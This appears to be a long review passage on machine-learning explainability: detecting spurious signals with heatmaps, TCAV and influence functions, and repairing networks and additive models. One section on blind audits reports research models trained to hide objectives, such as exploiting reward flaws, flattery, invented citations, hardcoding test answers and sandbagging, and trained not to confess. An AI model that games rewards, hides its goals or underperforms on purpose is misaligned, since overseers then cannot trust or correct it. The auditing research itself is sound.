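The researchers compared heatmaps using an index of visual similarity that is 1 for identical images. As a rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate, and above 0.75 is high. The table shows the range of average scores over the three tasks.

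| Measure | Tag: gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients | Tag: Guided Backpropagation | Blur: gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients | Blur: Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | 0.47–0.79 | 0.76–0.88 | 0.13–0.31 | 0.13–0.35 |
| Cause for concern | 0.32–0.42 | 0.64–0.75 | 0.22–0.38 | 0.64–0.71 |
| False alarm | 0.45–0.68 | 0.68–0.73 | 0.33–0.56 | 0.51–0.73 |

The heatmaps highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, and the results for stripes were similar. The heatmaps mostly failed to highlight the blur, even though the researchers knew exactly where it was.

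The heatmaps also highlighted the tag when the network ignored it. On the dog photographs, the gradient heatmaps of normal networks had a similarity of 0.76 to a map of the tag alone, compared with 0.71 for the spurious networks. A user who saw the tag highlighted would therefore have learned almost nothing about whether the network used it. Guided Backpropagation was best at highlighting a known tag, but its heatmaps looked much the same for both kinds of network.

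The cause-for-concern scores are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues read them as a failure to detect unknown signals, but on their own scale most of the scores indicate only weak similarity, so the heatmaps of spurious and normal networks differed. That difference may not mean much, because two normal networks trained from different random weights would also produce somewhat different heatmaps. The paper's tables do not include that comparison, so the scores alone are not enough to tell whether a user would have had reason to worry.

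TCAV can confirm a fault only if researchers already suspect it. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them by name, and it raised fewer false alarms than the heatmaps. It did not detect the blur. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the finger joints and the wrist, the scores of spurious and normal networks did not differ significantly.

With influence functions, the signal appeared more often among the top-ranked training images when the network relied on it, and this held for all three signals. But the user had to start from an image that contained the signal and notice that the top-ranked images shared it. A common check on such rankings is whether the top images belong to the same class as the image in question, but this check could even make a network that relied on the signal look better.

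### What 200 people noticed

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to judge dog-breed networks, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants saw the network's predictions with SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV scores, influential training images or no explanation, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the network for use. The researchers told a random half of the groups about possible spurious signals. The median ratings were:

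| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Spurious network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Spurious network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

No group rejected the spurious network without a warning. Among participants who were warned, those who saw TCAV scores rejected it, but those who saw heatmaps or influential images did not.

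The explanations were slightly useful to people who had not been warned. Their median rating of the spurious network fell from 4 without an explanation to 3 with any of them, a statistically significant drop. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, the normal network kept its rating of 4, so these explanations seem to have made people slightly more suspicious of only the spurious network. Influential images lowered the rating of both networks. A rating in the middle of the scale is still a weak safeguard, since it would not necessarily stop a hospital from using the network.

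### Replacing the human reader with a classifier

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, objected to the similarity measures. They made artificial heatmaps for a network that relied on a stripe, one set highlighting exactly the right places and another consisting of pure noise. The perfect heatmaps scored 1.00 on the known-signal measure and the noise scored 0.97, while both scored above 0.99 on the cause-for-concern measure. Without a baseline for comparison, these similarity scores cannot show whether an explanation contains useful information.

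Their alternative is to train a classifier to tell spurious networks from normal ones from their explanations. For each planted signal, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal networks to recognise shapes in simple computer-generated images. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on explanations from the remaining 60. The explainer's score is the classifier's accuracy, and guessing would score 0.5.

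Heatmaps from Integrated Gradients scored between 0.72 and 0.83 on one dataset, depending on the signal, and at least 0.98 on the other. Over the two datasets, influential training images scored between 0.68 and 0.89, and a method that extracts concepts from the network scored between 0.57 and 0.74. The heatmaps on the second dataset revealed the spurious networks even when the image lacked the signal and belonged to a class the signal had never accompanied, but people could see nothing wrong in these heatmaps. By the cause-for-concern measure, heatmaps from the two kinds of network had a similarity of 0.81 to 0.85, which Adebayo and colleagues would call high.

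The two papers therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. Adebayo and colleagues asked whether a person would notice the fault, while Cardozo and colleagues asked whether the explanation contains any trace of it. A radiologist cannot directly use a trace that only a trained classifier can detect.

The classifier also had a large advantage over anyone facing an unknown fault, because it had learned from 70 networks with the same signal it was looking for. A hospital copying this method would have to guess the signal first. If it guessed that a tag might matter, it could test that without the classifier, by adding the tag to some X-rays and seeing whether the answers changed, as the spurious score does. The results would be more useful if a classifier trained on some signals could recognise a network that relied on a different one.

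### Blind audits of language models

Since 2025, researchers have run similar tests on large language models, the networks behind chatbots. In a *blind audit*, one group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour and a second group tries to find it. Some of the second group's tools read the model's *activations*, the numbers that its internal units produce while it processes text. A *sparse autoencoder*, for example, splits the activations into components that researchers can label with a topic.

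*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 game in which three of four human teams discovered a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the system that rewarded it. Sparse autoencoders were one of several techniques available, so the result does not show how much they contributed. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that an AI agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools later solved the same game in 13% of attempts. The agent tended to stick to its early guesses, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%.

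Access to the training data can make such a search much easier, but outside auditors often lack it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave agents a tool that translates activations into text. One copy of the language model describes the activations, and a second copy tries to reconstruct them from the description. Agents with this tool did better than baseline agents on the 2025 game, and could succeed without the data that had produced the hidden objective. The commentator Dubach (2026), in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, puts their success rate at 12–15%, which is four to five times the baseline but still means that most attempts failed.

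A broader comparison found less benefit from tools that read activations. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery, inventing citations and a secret preference for Russia's interests, in 56 versions of one language model. They trained half of the versions on example conversations and half on documents describing the behaviour, then trained all of them not to confess. An AI agent investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

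With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The most helpful added tool used another model to write many varied openings for the target model to continue. It raised success to 58.0% without using any activations. Tools that use the model's internals raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, which were trained on documents and had the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, these tools made the agent slightly worse on average.

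Individual cases were more encouraging. One model was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, which pointed to components about regulation and criticism of government. However, it succeeded in 15 runs with a tool that made the model continue from different openings to its answers. Another model cheated on programming tests by writing the expected answers into its code. The sparse autoencoder gave a good clue by pointing to programming-contest problems, but the agent asked only general questions about programming and missed the cheating.

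One tool also produced false leads. It altered the activations to make the model more honest, but the model then often reported faults it did not have. Agents wasted time investigating these, and their overall success rate fell to 22.3%. Human auditors can make similar mistakes. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team tried to identify which of several models were hiding their abilities. The team could read activations as well as outputs, but it misclassified most of the models, including some harmless ones.

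### Tools that add something to the outputs

An audit can overstate a tool's contribution if the model would have revealed the behaviour without it. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this by training 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. Each input had ten fields, such as the price and colour of a car, and the rule used between one and four of them. Some models learned to explain their rule correctly, some learned to explain it falsely, and some were not trained to explain it. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions, with or without the output of one tool, and had to predict the model's other decisions. The table gives the agent's accuracy in per cent.

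| What the agent saw besides ten decisions | No explanation training | True explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Asking the model was the best method when it explained itself truthfully. When it did not, relevance patching, a refined version of the gradient, added about four or five points, and plain gradients added about three. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing, which tries to map the chain of internal steps leading to an answer, added almost nothing.

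Relevance patching improved the agent's ability to find the relevant fields more than its ability to predict decisions. For models without explanation training, it raised the agent's score for finding fields from 62% to 78%. This score falls when the agent misses relevant fields or names irrelevant ones. Knowing the fields was not enough to predict every decision, because the agent still had to work out the thresholds.

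Zhong and colleagues also examined why the tools differed, and found that gradient scores depended mainly on whether a field mattered to the decision. The other tools' scores depended more on which field was being scored, or had no clear connection to the rule. They showed that the model represented the car's colour, for instance, but not whether colour affected the answer. The heatmaps that highlighted a tag the network ignored had the same weakness.

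### Planted faults and natural ones

A planted behaviour may be easier to find than a fault that arises by accident. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to plant three harmless habits in models, such as mentioning submarines in conversations about the military. They adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often, but how easily the tools found it still varied greatly with the training method. A habit was often harder to find when the researchers mixed the relevant examples into the model's original training instead of adding them afterwards, and harder still when a new model learned the habit by imitating another model.

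In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested tools on behaviours that nobody had planted. In 26 of 30 attempts, one language model read a short program and answered that a function called with the numbers 10 and 2 returned values from 2 to 9, when the correct range was 2 to 11. The function's parameter names apparently caused the mistake, which occurred only once in 30 attempts after the researchers changed the names from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

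They collected many such cases and asked an AI agent to predict whether a given change to the prompt would change the behaviour. The agent could read the conversation and, in some conditions, use one of three tools: a sparse autoencoder, the tool that translates activations into text, or a model trained to answer questions about activations. None of the tools improved its predictions, and this held for two target models and for agents from three companies. The November 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* likewise reports no clear gain when agents use models that answer questions about activations.

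Karvonen and colleagues suggest a reason for the contrast with planted behaviours. If researchers train a model to keep a word secret, that word may stand out because it appears in the model's activations during a conversation about something else. In the natural cases, the cause is usually already in the prompt. The activations show both the cause and the behaviour, but the tools rarely show that one leads to the other. The text descriptions explicitly stated the causal link in only 0.6% of the cases where the change to the prompt altered the behaviour.

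In this experiment, the agent judged whether a suggested cause was right. A tool might still help people think of causes they would otherwise have missed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give a promising example, in which an early version of the language model Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The text descriptions suggested that the model had inferred that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.

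Karvonen and colleagues reply that another language model could guess this cause from a description of the behaviour alone. That weakens the case for the tool, but a cause that is easy to guess in hindsight may still take a long time to find. The researchers had already noticed the strange answers, so the tool helped to diagnose a known fault rather than reveal an unsuspected one.

Karvonen and colleagues found their own cases without reading activations. A language model searched another model's answers to real users' prompts for unexpected behaviour, then ran between 5 and 15 experiments, changing the prompt and counting how often the behaviour occurred. Each investigation cost about one or two dollars. The method only works if something in the answers looks odd, and a low risk score for one patient with asthma might not look odd. A readable model would show the whole pattern, though someone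 would still have to notice it.

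## Can explanations guide the repair of a black box?

Finding a fault in a black box does not remove it. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, object that methods like LIME "cannot correct the problems they reveal". Taken literally, this is true of every post hoc explanation. For example, if a hospital redraws the asthma curve in a GAM fitted to the pneumonia network, the network does not change.

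The hospital could replace the network with the edited GAM, but it would have to accept the GAM's accuracy. For pneumonia the loss would be small, since the network and its additive surrogate had the same AUC. For bicycle rentals the surrogate's typical error was more than twice the network's, and the additive surrogate of $4x_1x_2$ was wrong for every patient even before editing. A surrogate also reproduces some of the network's mistakes, so a hospital willing to use a GAM would usually do better to train one on the real outcomes.

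Explanations can still help with repair, because someone who learns of a fault from an explanation can change the black box by other means.

### Repairs that need only a diagnosis

The three ways of retraining the pneumonia networks that Caruana and colleagues mention all require the training data, and each has its own risk.

The simplest repair is to drop the asthma feature, but a network may recover part of the information from other features. The pneumonia records also list wheezing and chronic lung disease, both of which are common in people with asthma. Leaving out the asthmatics removes the misleading cases, but also everything else the network could have learned from those patients. It would still score new asthmatics, despite having no data on them. Relabelling the asthmatics as deaths would reverse the pattern, but the network would learn that pneumonia kills nearly every asthmatic,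 which is also false and would hide the difference between mild and severe cases. Training on records of asthmatics who had received ordinary care would be better than any of these repairs, but doctors could not ethically withhold intensive care to collect them.

A hospital can also override the network's output with a rule, such as admitting every pneumonia patient with asthma whatever their score. The rule needs neither the training data nor the network's weights, so it would work even for a secret model. It does exactly what is intended for the patients it covers, but the score itself stays wrong, which matters if anyone uses it for another purpose, such as deciding who gets the last free bed. The rule must also identify the affected cases from the input, which is easy when they are marked by a recorded diagnosis and much harder when they are marked by a blurred background in a photograph.

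All of these repairs use the explanation only to diagnose the error. That is not enough for images and text, where there is no column to delete. A hospital tag on an X-ray, for example, is a patch of pixels. Researchers have therefore developed methods that use the explanation, or a person's corrections to it, in the repair itself.

### Penalising attributions to forbidden features

Ross and colleagues add a term to the quantity that training minimises:

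$$L=-\sum_n\log p_n(c_n)+\lambda_1\sum_{n,d}A_{nd}\,s_{nd}^2+\lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2,\qquad s_{nd}=\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_c\log p_n(c)$$

The first term is the usual training error, where $p_n(c)$ is the probability the network gives to class $c$ for example $n$, and $c_n$ is the correct class. The second term contains the correction, which a person specifies by setting $A_{nd}$ to 1 if feature $d$ of example $n$ should not matter, and to 0 otherwise. The derivative $s_{nd}$ measures how much the network's log probabilities would change if that feature changed slightly, so the term is large when the network is sensitive to features that should not matter. The third term keeps the weights $\theta_i$ small, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of the two penalties.

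To test this, researchers put a small grey square in one corner of each picture of a handwritten digit. In the training pictures the shade of the square encoded the digit, and in the test pictures it was random. A network trained normally scored 99.6% on the training pictures and 55% on the test pictures. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to 96%, which is what the same kind of network scores on digits without squares.

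A second test used tabular data that combined measurements of flowers with measurements of tumours, so that either set could predict the label. Removing the flower measurements from the test data cut an ordinary network's accuracy from 92% to 81%, whereas a network with the penalty scored almost the same with and without them. LIME would have been a poor guide here, because it found only one important feature, a tumour measurement.

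The method can work with few annotated examples. On a set of artificial colour images, about 1,000 marked examples (5% of the data) made the network switch to a different rule, and 50 were enough if every training batch included some of them. Choosing $\lambda_1$ is harder because developers normally choose such settings by accuracy on held-out data, and if those data contain the same shortcut, the network that exploits it may score best. Ross and colleagues recommend increasing $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms are about equal, and found that missing this point by a factor of ten made little difference.

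The derivative describes only very small changes, so a network could be insensitive to tiny changes in the shade of a square and still give different answers for a dark square and a light one. A low penalty would not by itself show that the network had stopped using the squares. The convincing evidence is its accuracy when the squares are shaded randomly.

The method also has a version for people who do not know which features to forbid. It trains one network, marks the features that network is most sensitive to, trains a second network with a penalty on those features, and repeats the process. An expert then chooses among the resulting networks. On the digits, the second network matched the baseline, although nobody had marked the squares as forbidden. On real data, the expert would have to choose by reading explanations, and people who judged dog-breed networks that way seldom rejected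 the faulty one.

### Correcting explanations during training

In *explanatory interactive learning*, a user corrects explanations while training goes on. Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, describe the following loop:

1. The program selects an example and shows the user the model's prediction with an explanation, for instance from LIME.
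2. If the prediction is wrong, the user supplies the correct label. If it is right but the explanation highlights something irrelevant, the user marks that part.
3. The program makes copies of the example in which the marked part has random values, or values from other examples of the same class, and keeps the label. Alternatively, it uses the mark in a penalty like that of Ross and colleagues.
4. The program retrains the model and selects another example.

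The altered copies train the model to give the same answer when the marked part changes. Since they are only extra training data, this version works with any kind of model.

In the main experiment, a network detected a fungal disease in sugar beet leaf samples from images that record many wavelengths of light. It was 99% accurate, which Schramowski and colleagues considered suspiciously good for such a hard task. Heatmaps showed that the network was using the nutrient gel around the leaves. After correction, its accuracy on the same kind of images fell to 95%. When the researchers replaced the background in the test images with the average colour of the whole image, the original network scored 50%, no better than guessing, and the corrected one scored 82%. When they used the average colour of the background instead, the scores were 81% and 87%. On ordinary colour photographs, the correction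 did not completely remove the influence of the background.

A correction can thus lower accuracy on data that contain the shortcut and raise it on data that don't. The same may be true of another of their tests, in which a network recognised horses by a photographer's tag in the corner of the picture. The corrected network ignored the tag, but its test accuracy across five classes fell from 78% to 73%, perhaps partly because the tag had also helped identify horses in the test photographs.

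Schramowski and colleagues offer their method as an addition to Rudin's advice to stop explaining black boxes, and say that people should start interacting with the explanations. In their benchmark tests, however, a program took the user's place and marked every irrelevant part without error.

A recent test with simulated users had weaker results. In *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification*, Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues (2026) trained a network to classify people in photographs as male or female, and marked everything outside the people's outlines as irrelevant. They tried altered copies, a gradient penalty, and both together, in 22 settings. The uncorrected network was 74.6% accurate. Accuracy fell in 20 of the settings, to as low as 62.9%. The best result was 75.4%, a gain of about two pictures in a test set of 257.

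The background's share of the heatmap did fall, from 74% to 51% in one of the better settings, while accuracy fell to 73.3%. But in this setting the network had been trained to produce heatmaps that avoid the background, so better heatmaps are weak evidence that it uses the background less.

Satriani and colleagues also report fairer errors. In one setting, women's share of misclassified people fell from 53.8% to 52.0%. But accuracy in that setting was only 66.1%, so the network misclassified more women and more men than before.

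Marking explanations also costs money. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) gives a price of 1.2 cents for labelling an image and 3.6 cents for drawing a box around its important region, and reports that the boxes reduce the number of images needed at least threefold, and up to tenfold for very small datasets. It concludes that buying both is cheaper than buying more labels. But if workers charge for the two tasks separately, an image with both costs four times as much as one with only a label, so a threefold reduction doesn't cover the extra cost. Buying boxes may still be worthwhile in fields like medicine, where images are scarce.

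### Removing a direction from the activations

Retraining a large network repeatedly takes a lot of compute. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) proposes, among other repairs, inserting an extra layer into a finished network to block the spurious signal. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from people.

The method needs images of one class with the signal and without it. It records the network's activations at some layer for both groups and finds the direction $v$, with length 1, that leads from the average activation without the signal to the average with it. The new layer then changes every activation $a$ to

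$$a' = a - v\,v^{\top}(a-z)$$

where $z$ is the average activation without the signal. The product $v^{\top}(a-z)$ is the distance of $a$ from that average along $v$. After the subtraction, all images have the same value along $v$, so later layers cannot use this direction to tell whether the tag is present.

Removing the direction can do harm if it also carries something useful. Suppose a layer has only two units, a beard adds $(1, 0)$ to the activation, a necktie adds $(0.6, 0.8)$, and $z$ is zero. For a bearded man without a tie, removing the necktie direction changes the activation from $(1, 0)$ to $(0.64, -0.48)$, which weakens the beard signal by 36%.

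*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2025) found such overlaps in networks trained on celebrity photographs, where beards and neckties often appear together. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) warns of the same "collateral damage" to images that never contained the signal.

Erogullari and colleagues reduced the overlap by fitting the directions for many concepts together and penalizing any that were not at right angles. The directions became almost perfectly perpendicular and separated images with and without each concept nearly as well as before. If the penalty is too strong, however, the directions no longer correspond to the concepts. Perpendicular directions also don't prevent every error. In the two-unit example, removing $(0, 1)$, the direction perpendicular to the beard, leaves beards intact but turns a necktie into $(0.6, 0)$, which later layers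 cannot distinguish from a faint beard.

*Reactive Model Correction* (2024) instead removes the direction only under certain conditions, for example when a detector finds the signal in the image. Clean images then pass through unchanged, as long as the detector is right.

### Five repairs compared

In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) compared five repairs on the same faulty image networks. For most tasks, they used only 1,000 images for training and validation and made the spurious signal very strong. In the symmetric version of a task, the signal matched the label in 98% of the images of each class. In the asymmetric version, half of the images in one class had the signal, compared with 2% in the other.

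Two of the repairs do not use explanations. One retrains the last layer on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each combination of class and signal, and the other retrains the whole network with extra weight on the combinations where it does worst. Two others use a direction like the one above. One removes the direction and then retrains the later layers, and the other penalises the network for being sensitive to it.

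The fifth repair uses *counterfactuals*, images that a generator has altered just enough to change the network's answer. An expert decides whether the correct answer has changed too. If it has not, the image goes into the training data with its original label. A second network, trained on unbiased data, acted as the expert in the experiment.

The table shows each network's accuracy, in per cent, on the combination of class and signal where it did worst. The first four repairs had correct information about which images contained the signal.

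| Task and spurious signal | No repair | Last layer | Extra weight | Remove direction | Penalise direction | Counter-factuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling; watermark (symmetric) | 7.3 | 34.1 | 4.8 | 27.6 | 32.6 | 51.2 |
| Blond hair; gender (symmetric) | 38.2 | 35.8 | 39.4 | 38.8 | 55.8 | 52.1 |
| Breast cancer; hospital's colour tint (symmetric) | 9.2 | 23.0 | 53.9 | 62.6 | 68.7 | 45.9 |
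| Breast cancer; hospital's colour tint (asymmetric) | 42.1 | 60.5 | 75.6 | 65.3 | 54.9 | 36.2 |
| Stage of ovarian follicle; size | 48.1 | 70.8 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

Most repairs helped, often a great deal, but no method was best in every test, and three results were worse than no repair. The counterfactual method had the highest average accuracy over the four combinations in six of nine tests, but its expert had learned from balanced data, which a real owner might not have. Retraining the last layer was at a disadvantage on most tasks because its balanced set contained only eight images of each combination. On the follicle task it had 93 of each and got the highest figure in that row, but the figures there are rough because the test set has only about 150 images.

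The first four methods require someone to know which images contain the signal. Delzer and Bender tried to get this information from explanations by grouping images with similar heatmaps. This worked well when the signal was the brightness of the background in simple artificial images. They obtained usable groups in five of the nine tests. In the smiling task, only 20% of the images the method placed in one of the rare combinations belonged there. In other cases, the groups reflected an accidental black bar or the colour of the background. Automatic grouping almost never worked, so they drew the groups by hand, with the advantage of knowing what to look for.

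Repairs based on incorrect groups can make a network worse. In the asymmetric cancer task, removing the direction raised the worst accuracy from 42.1% to 65.3% when the group information was correct, but lowered it to 32.2% when the information came from the heatmaps. Extra weighting and the direction penalty also left the network worse than before. This kind of failure would be hard to notice in advance because the validation data contained only two images of each rare combination.

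### Deleting features that a person judges irrelevant

These methods need examples of the signal before they can remove it. SHIFT, a method from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), instead breaks a language model's activations into components, and a person judges which of them should not matter.

The components come from sparse autoencoders, some of the tools that the AI agents in the blind audits used. Single units in a network often respond to several unrelated things, and a common hypothesis is that the network stores more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions. It approximates each activation $x$ as a sum

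$$x \approx \hat x = \sum_j z_j d_j$$

in which the directions $d_j$ typically outnumber the units by 16 to 64 times and most of the strengths $z_j$ are zero. In the standard version, training minimises

$$\|x-\hat x\|^2+\lambda\sum_j |z_j|$$

The first part rewards an accurate copy and the second rewards using few directions at a time. Researchers work out what a direction stands for by reading the texts in which it is most active. In SHIFT, these directions are the "features".

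The researchers trained a classifier, built on a small language model, to distinguish professors from nurses using short biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label perfectly and nothing in the data indicated that profession was the intended task.

They then estimated how much each feature affected the classifier's accuracy and found 67 that mattered. After reading examples for each, they judged 55 irrelevant to profession, such as features that promote female-associated words, and set these to zero. They then retrained the classifier on the same biased data without those features. The table gives accuracies in per cent on a balanced set that also contains female professors and male nurses. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, so 50 is ideal.

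| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| After deleting 55 features | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| After deletion and retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

This is the clearest case of people using an explanation to repair a black box. The repaired classifier is almost as good as one trained on balanced data, and the information used to repair it came from people reading the features. The same procedure failed with the model's ordinary units because the researchers could not interpret them. Even when they used the balanced data to choose which 55 units to disable, accuracy for the worst group reached only 41.5%.

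The experiment's conditions also favoured the method, because the language model has only 70 million parameters, the classifier has two classes, and the researchers knew that gender was the problem. Any part of the computation that the autoencoders miss stays unreadable, so a fault there would remain uncorrected.

### Knowing where something is and knowing what to change

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a repair works best where an explanation locates the fault, using facts stored in the language model GPT-J.

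They located each fact by *causal tracing*. Given the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model assigns "Seattle" a probability of, say, 0.92. Adding random noise to the words "Space Needle" reduces that probability almost to zero. They then restore the original activations at a few neighbouring layers and measure how much of the probability returns. The layers that bring back the most seem to hold the fact.

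Next they used an editing method called ROME to replace the fact with a false one, changing weights at one layer at a time. Across 652 facts, the strength of the tracing effect at layer 6, where ROME normally edits, correlated at −0.13 with the edit's success. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

One reason may be that there was little variation in editing success to explain. ROME's average success score was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last. But they found much the same with other models, editing methods and measures of success, and tracing did not help them choose where to erase a fact either. Tracing was informative only for a task designed to resemble it, in which the edit makes the model give the true answer despite the noise. Even there, the choice of layer predicted success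 much better than the tracing results did.

Their result means that a successful edit at some layer does not prove that the model stored the fact there. It does not directly undermine SHIFT, because SHIFT selects features by their effect on the classifier, and tests on the balanced biographies confirmed that deleting those features worked.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) question whether the features that sparse autoencoders find are real. They compared ordinary sparse autoencoders with versions in which part of the autoencoder stayed at or near its random starting values. If the usual tests can recognise real features, the random versions should do much worse. The random versions scored 0.87 against 0.90 for the ordinary ones on an automated measure of feature interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on detecting known concepts with a few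 features, and 0.73 against 0.72 on making targeted changes to the model's answers.

The random versions were partly trained, since the rest of each autoencoder still learned. In one version, a direction could also move as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. The learned part could therefore be up to 0.6 times as long as the direction itself. Even so, a component with a convincing label, or one that changes the model's answers in the expected way, may not be a feature the model uses.

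Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. Four autoencoder designs each reproduced about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the best recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were common. This matters for a method like SHIFT, in which a person deletes features, because the autoencoder may have no feature for a spurious signal that appears in one text out of a thousand.

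### Checking that a repair worked

The most convincing results above all come from test data in which the signal no longer predicts the label: digits with randomly shaded squares, leaves on a neutral background, biographies of male nurses. A model's owner who has plenty of such data can often retrain on them and may not need an explanation, as the follicle results suggest. Without such data, the owner can still use SHIFT or an attribution penalty, but will have little evidence that the repair worked beyond a better-looking explanation.

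People can use explanations to decide what to penalise, alter or delete in a model, so the claim that explanations cannot repair one is too strong. This worked in the biographies, where the training data alone could not have shown what was wrong. But the network remains a black box after each of these repairs, so its owner has to test it to find the side effects. If the pneumonia team had changed the asthma weight in a logistic regression, they could have worked out the effect in advance, because the log odds would have shifted by the same amount for every patient with asthma and stayed the same for everyone else.

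## How is an interpretable model corrected?

Changing one weight in a logistic regression is an imprecise repair because the weight applies to every value of the feature. A generalized additive model (GAM) has a curve for each feature, so an editor can, for example, change the scores of patients aged over 100 without changing those of younger patients. The effect on any patient is easy to work out because the features' contributions are added together.

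### Why one part can change without the others

Most of the edited models described below are *explainable boosting machines* (EBMs), a type of GA2M that builds its curves out of small decision trees. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje, 2026) describes how they are trained. The program fits a very small tree to one feature, adds a small fraction of it to the model, moves to the next feature, and repeats the cycle up to thousands of times. Each tree uses only one feature, so the trees for a given feature, such as age, add up to a single curve made of flat steps. The program then adds pair functions in the same way.

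The finished model is a set of lookup tables, as Mitchell, Ver Hoef and colleagues (2025) point out in *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning*. Each range of a feature's values, or *bin*, has a score, and editing the model means replacing some of these scores.

The effect of deleting a term can depend on how the model is written. Suppose a model gives patients with asthma log odds 0.4 lower than otherwise identical patients without it. The asthma term could be −0.4 for asthmatics and 0 for everyone else, or it could be 0 for asthmatics and +0.4 for everyone else, with a baseline that is 0.4 lower. Both versions make the same predictions, but deleting the term raises the asthmatics' scores by 0.4 in the first and lowers everyone else's by 0.4 in the second.

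Centring removes this ambiguity. If $\bar f_j$ is the curve as it comes out of training and $E[\bar f_j]$ is its average over the training data, the program moves the average into the baseline:

$$s=\underbrace{\Big(\beta^{\text{init}}+\sum_j E[\bar f_j]\Big)}_{\beta_0}+\sum_j\underbrace{\big(\bar f_j(x_j)-E[\bar f_j]\big)}_{f_j(x_j)}$$

Here $\beta^{\text{init}}$ is the baseline before centring, and pair functions are centred the same way. The asthma term becomes −0.3 for asthmatics and +0.1 for the other three quarters of patients, so its average is zero. Deleting it raises the asthmatics' scores by 0.3 and lowers the others' by 0.1, so the average score stays the same. Caruana and colleagues call this property modularity. It holds exactly for the average log odds of the training patients. The average probability can still change slightly, and the average score would change at a hospital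 with a larger share of asthmatics.

The table shows the predicted risk of death for two patients with asthma under three versions of the asthma term. Before the term is added, one patient has a score of −2.2 and the other, who is much sicker, has a score of 0.

| Asthma term | Patient at −2.2 | Patient at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3, as trained | 7.6% | 43% |
| Deleted | 10% | 50% |
| Set to +0.3 | 13% | 57% |

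The same shift in log odds changes the sicker patient's probability more. An editor who sets the term to +0.3 should also check the bar for patients without asthma. It is still at +0.1, so asthma adds only 0.2 relative to them. The edit also raises the average score by 0.15, and centring the term again would not undo this, because it only moves the 0.15 into the baseline.

Deleting a feature's curve does not remove the pair functions that use that feature. If the model has a function of asthma and age, asthma will keep affecting predictions until the editor changes or removes that function too.

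### The pneumonia model of 2015

Caruana and colleagues returned to the pneumonia problem with a GA2M trained on the larger of the old datasets, which has 46 features and 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom died. The model has 56 terms (one curve for each feature and ten pair functions), few enough for an expert to look at all of them.

The asthma term lowered the predicted risk, as it had in the 1990s. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to protect patients, which nobody had recognised in the original study. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, like those with asthma, received earlier or more aggressive care. They proposed to investigate and, if that was the cause, to delete or redraw the terms for lung disease and chest pain.

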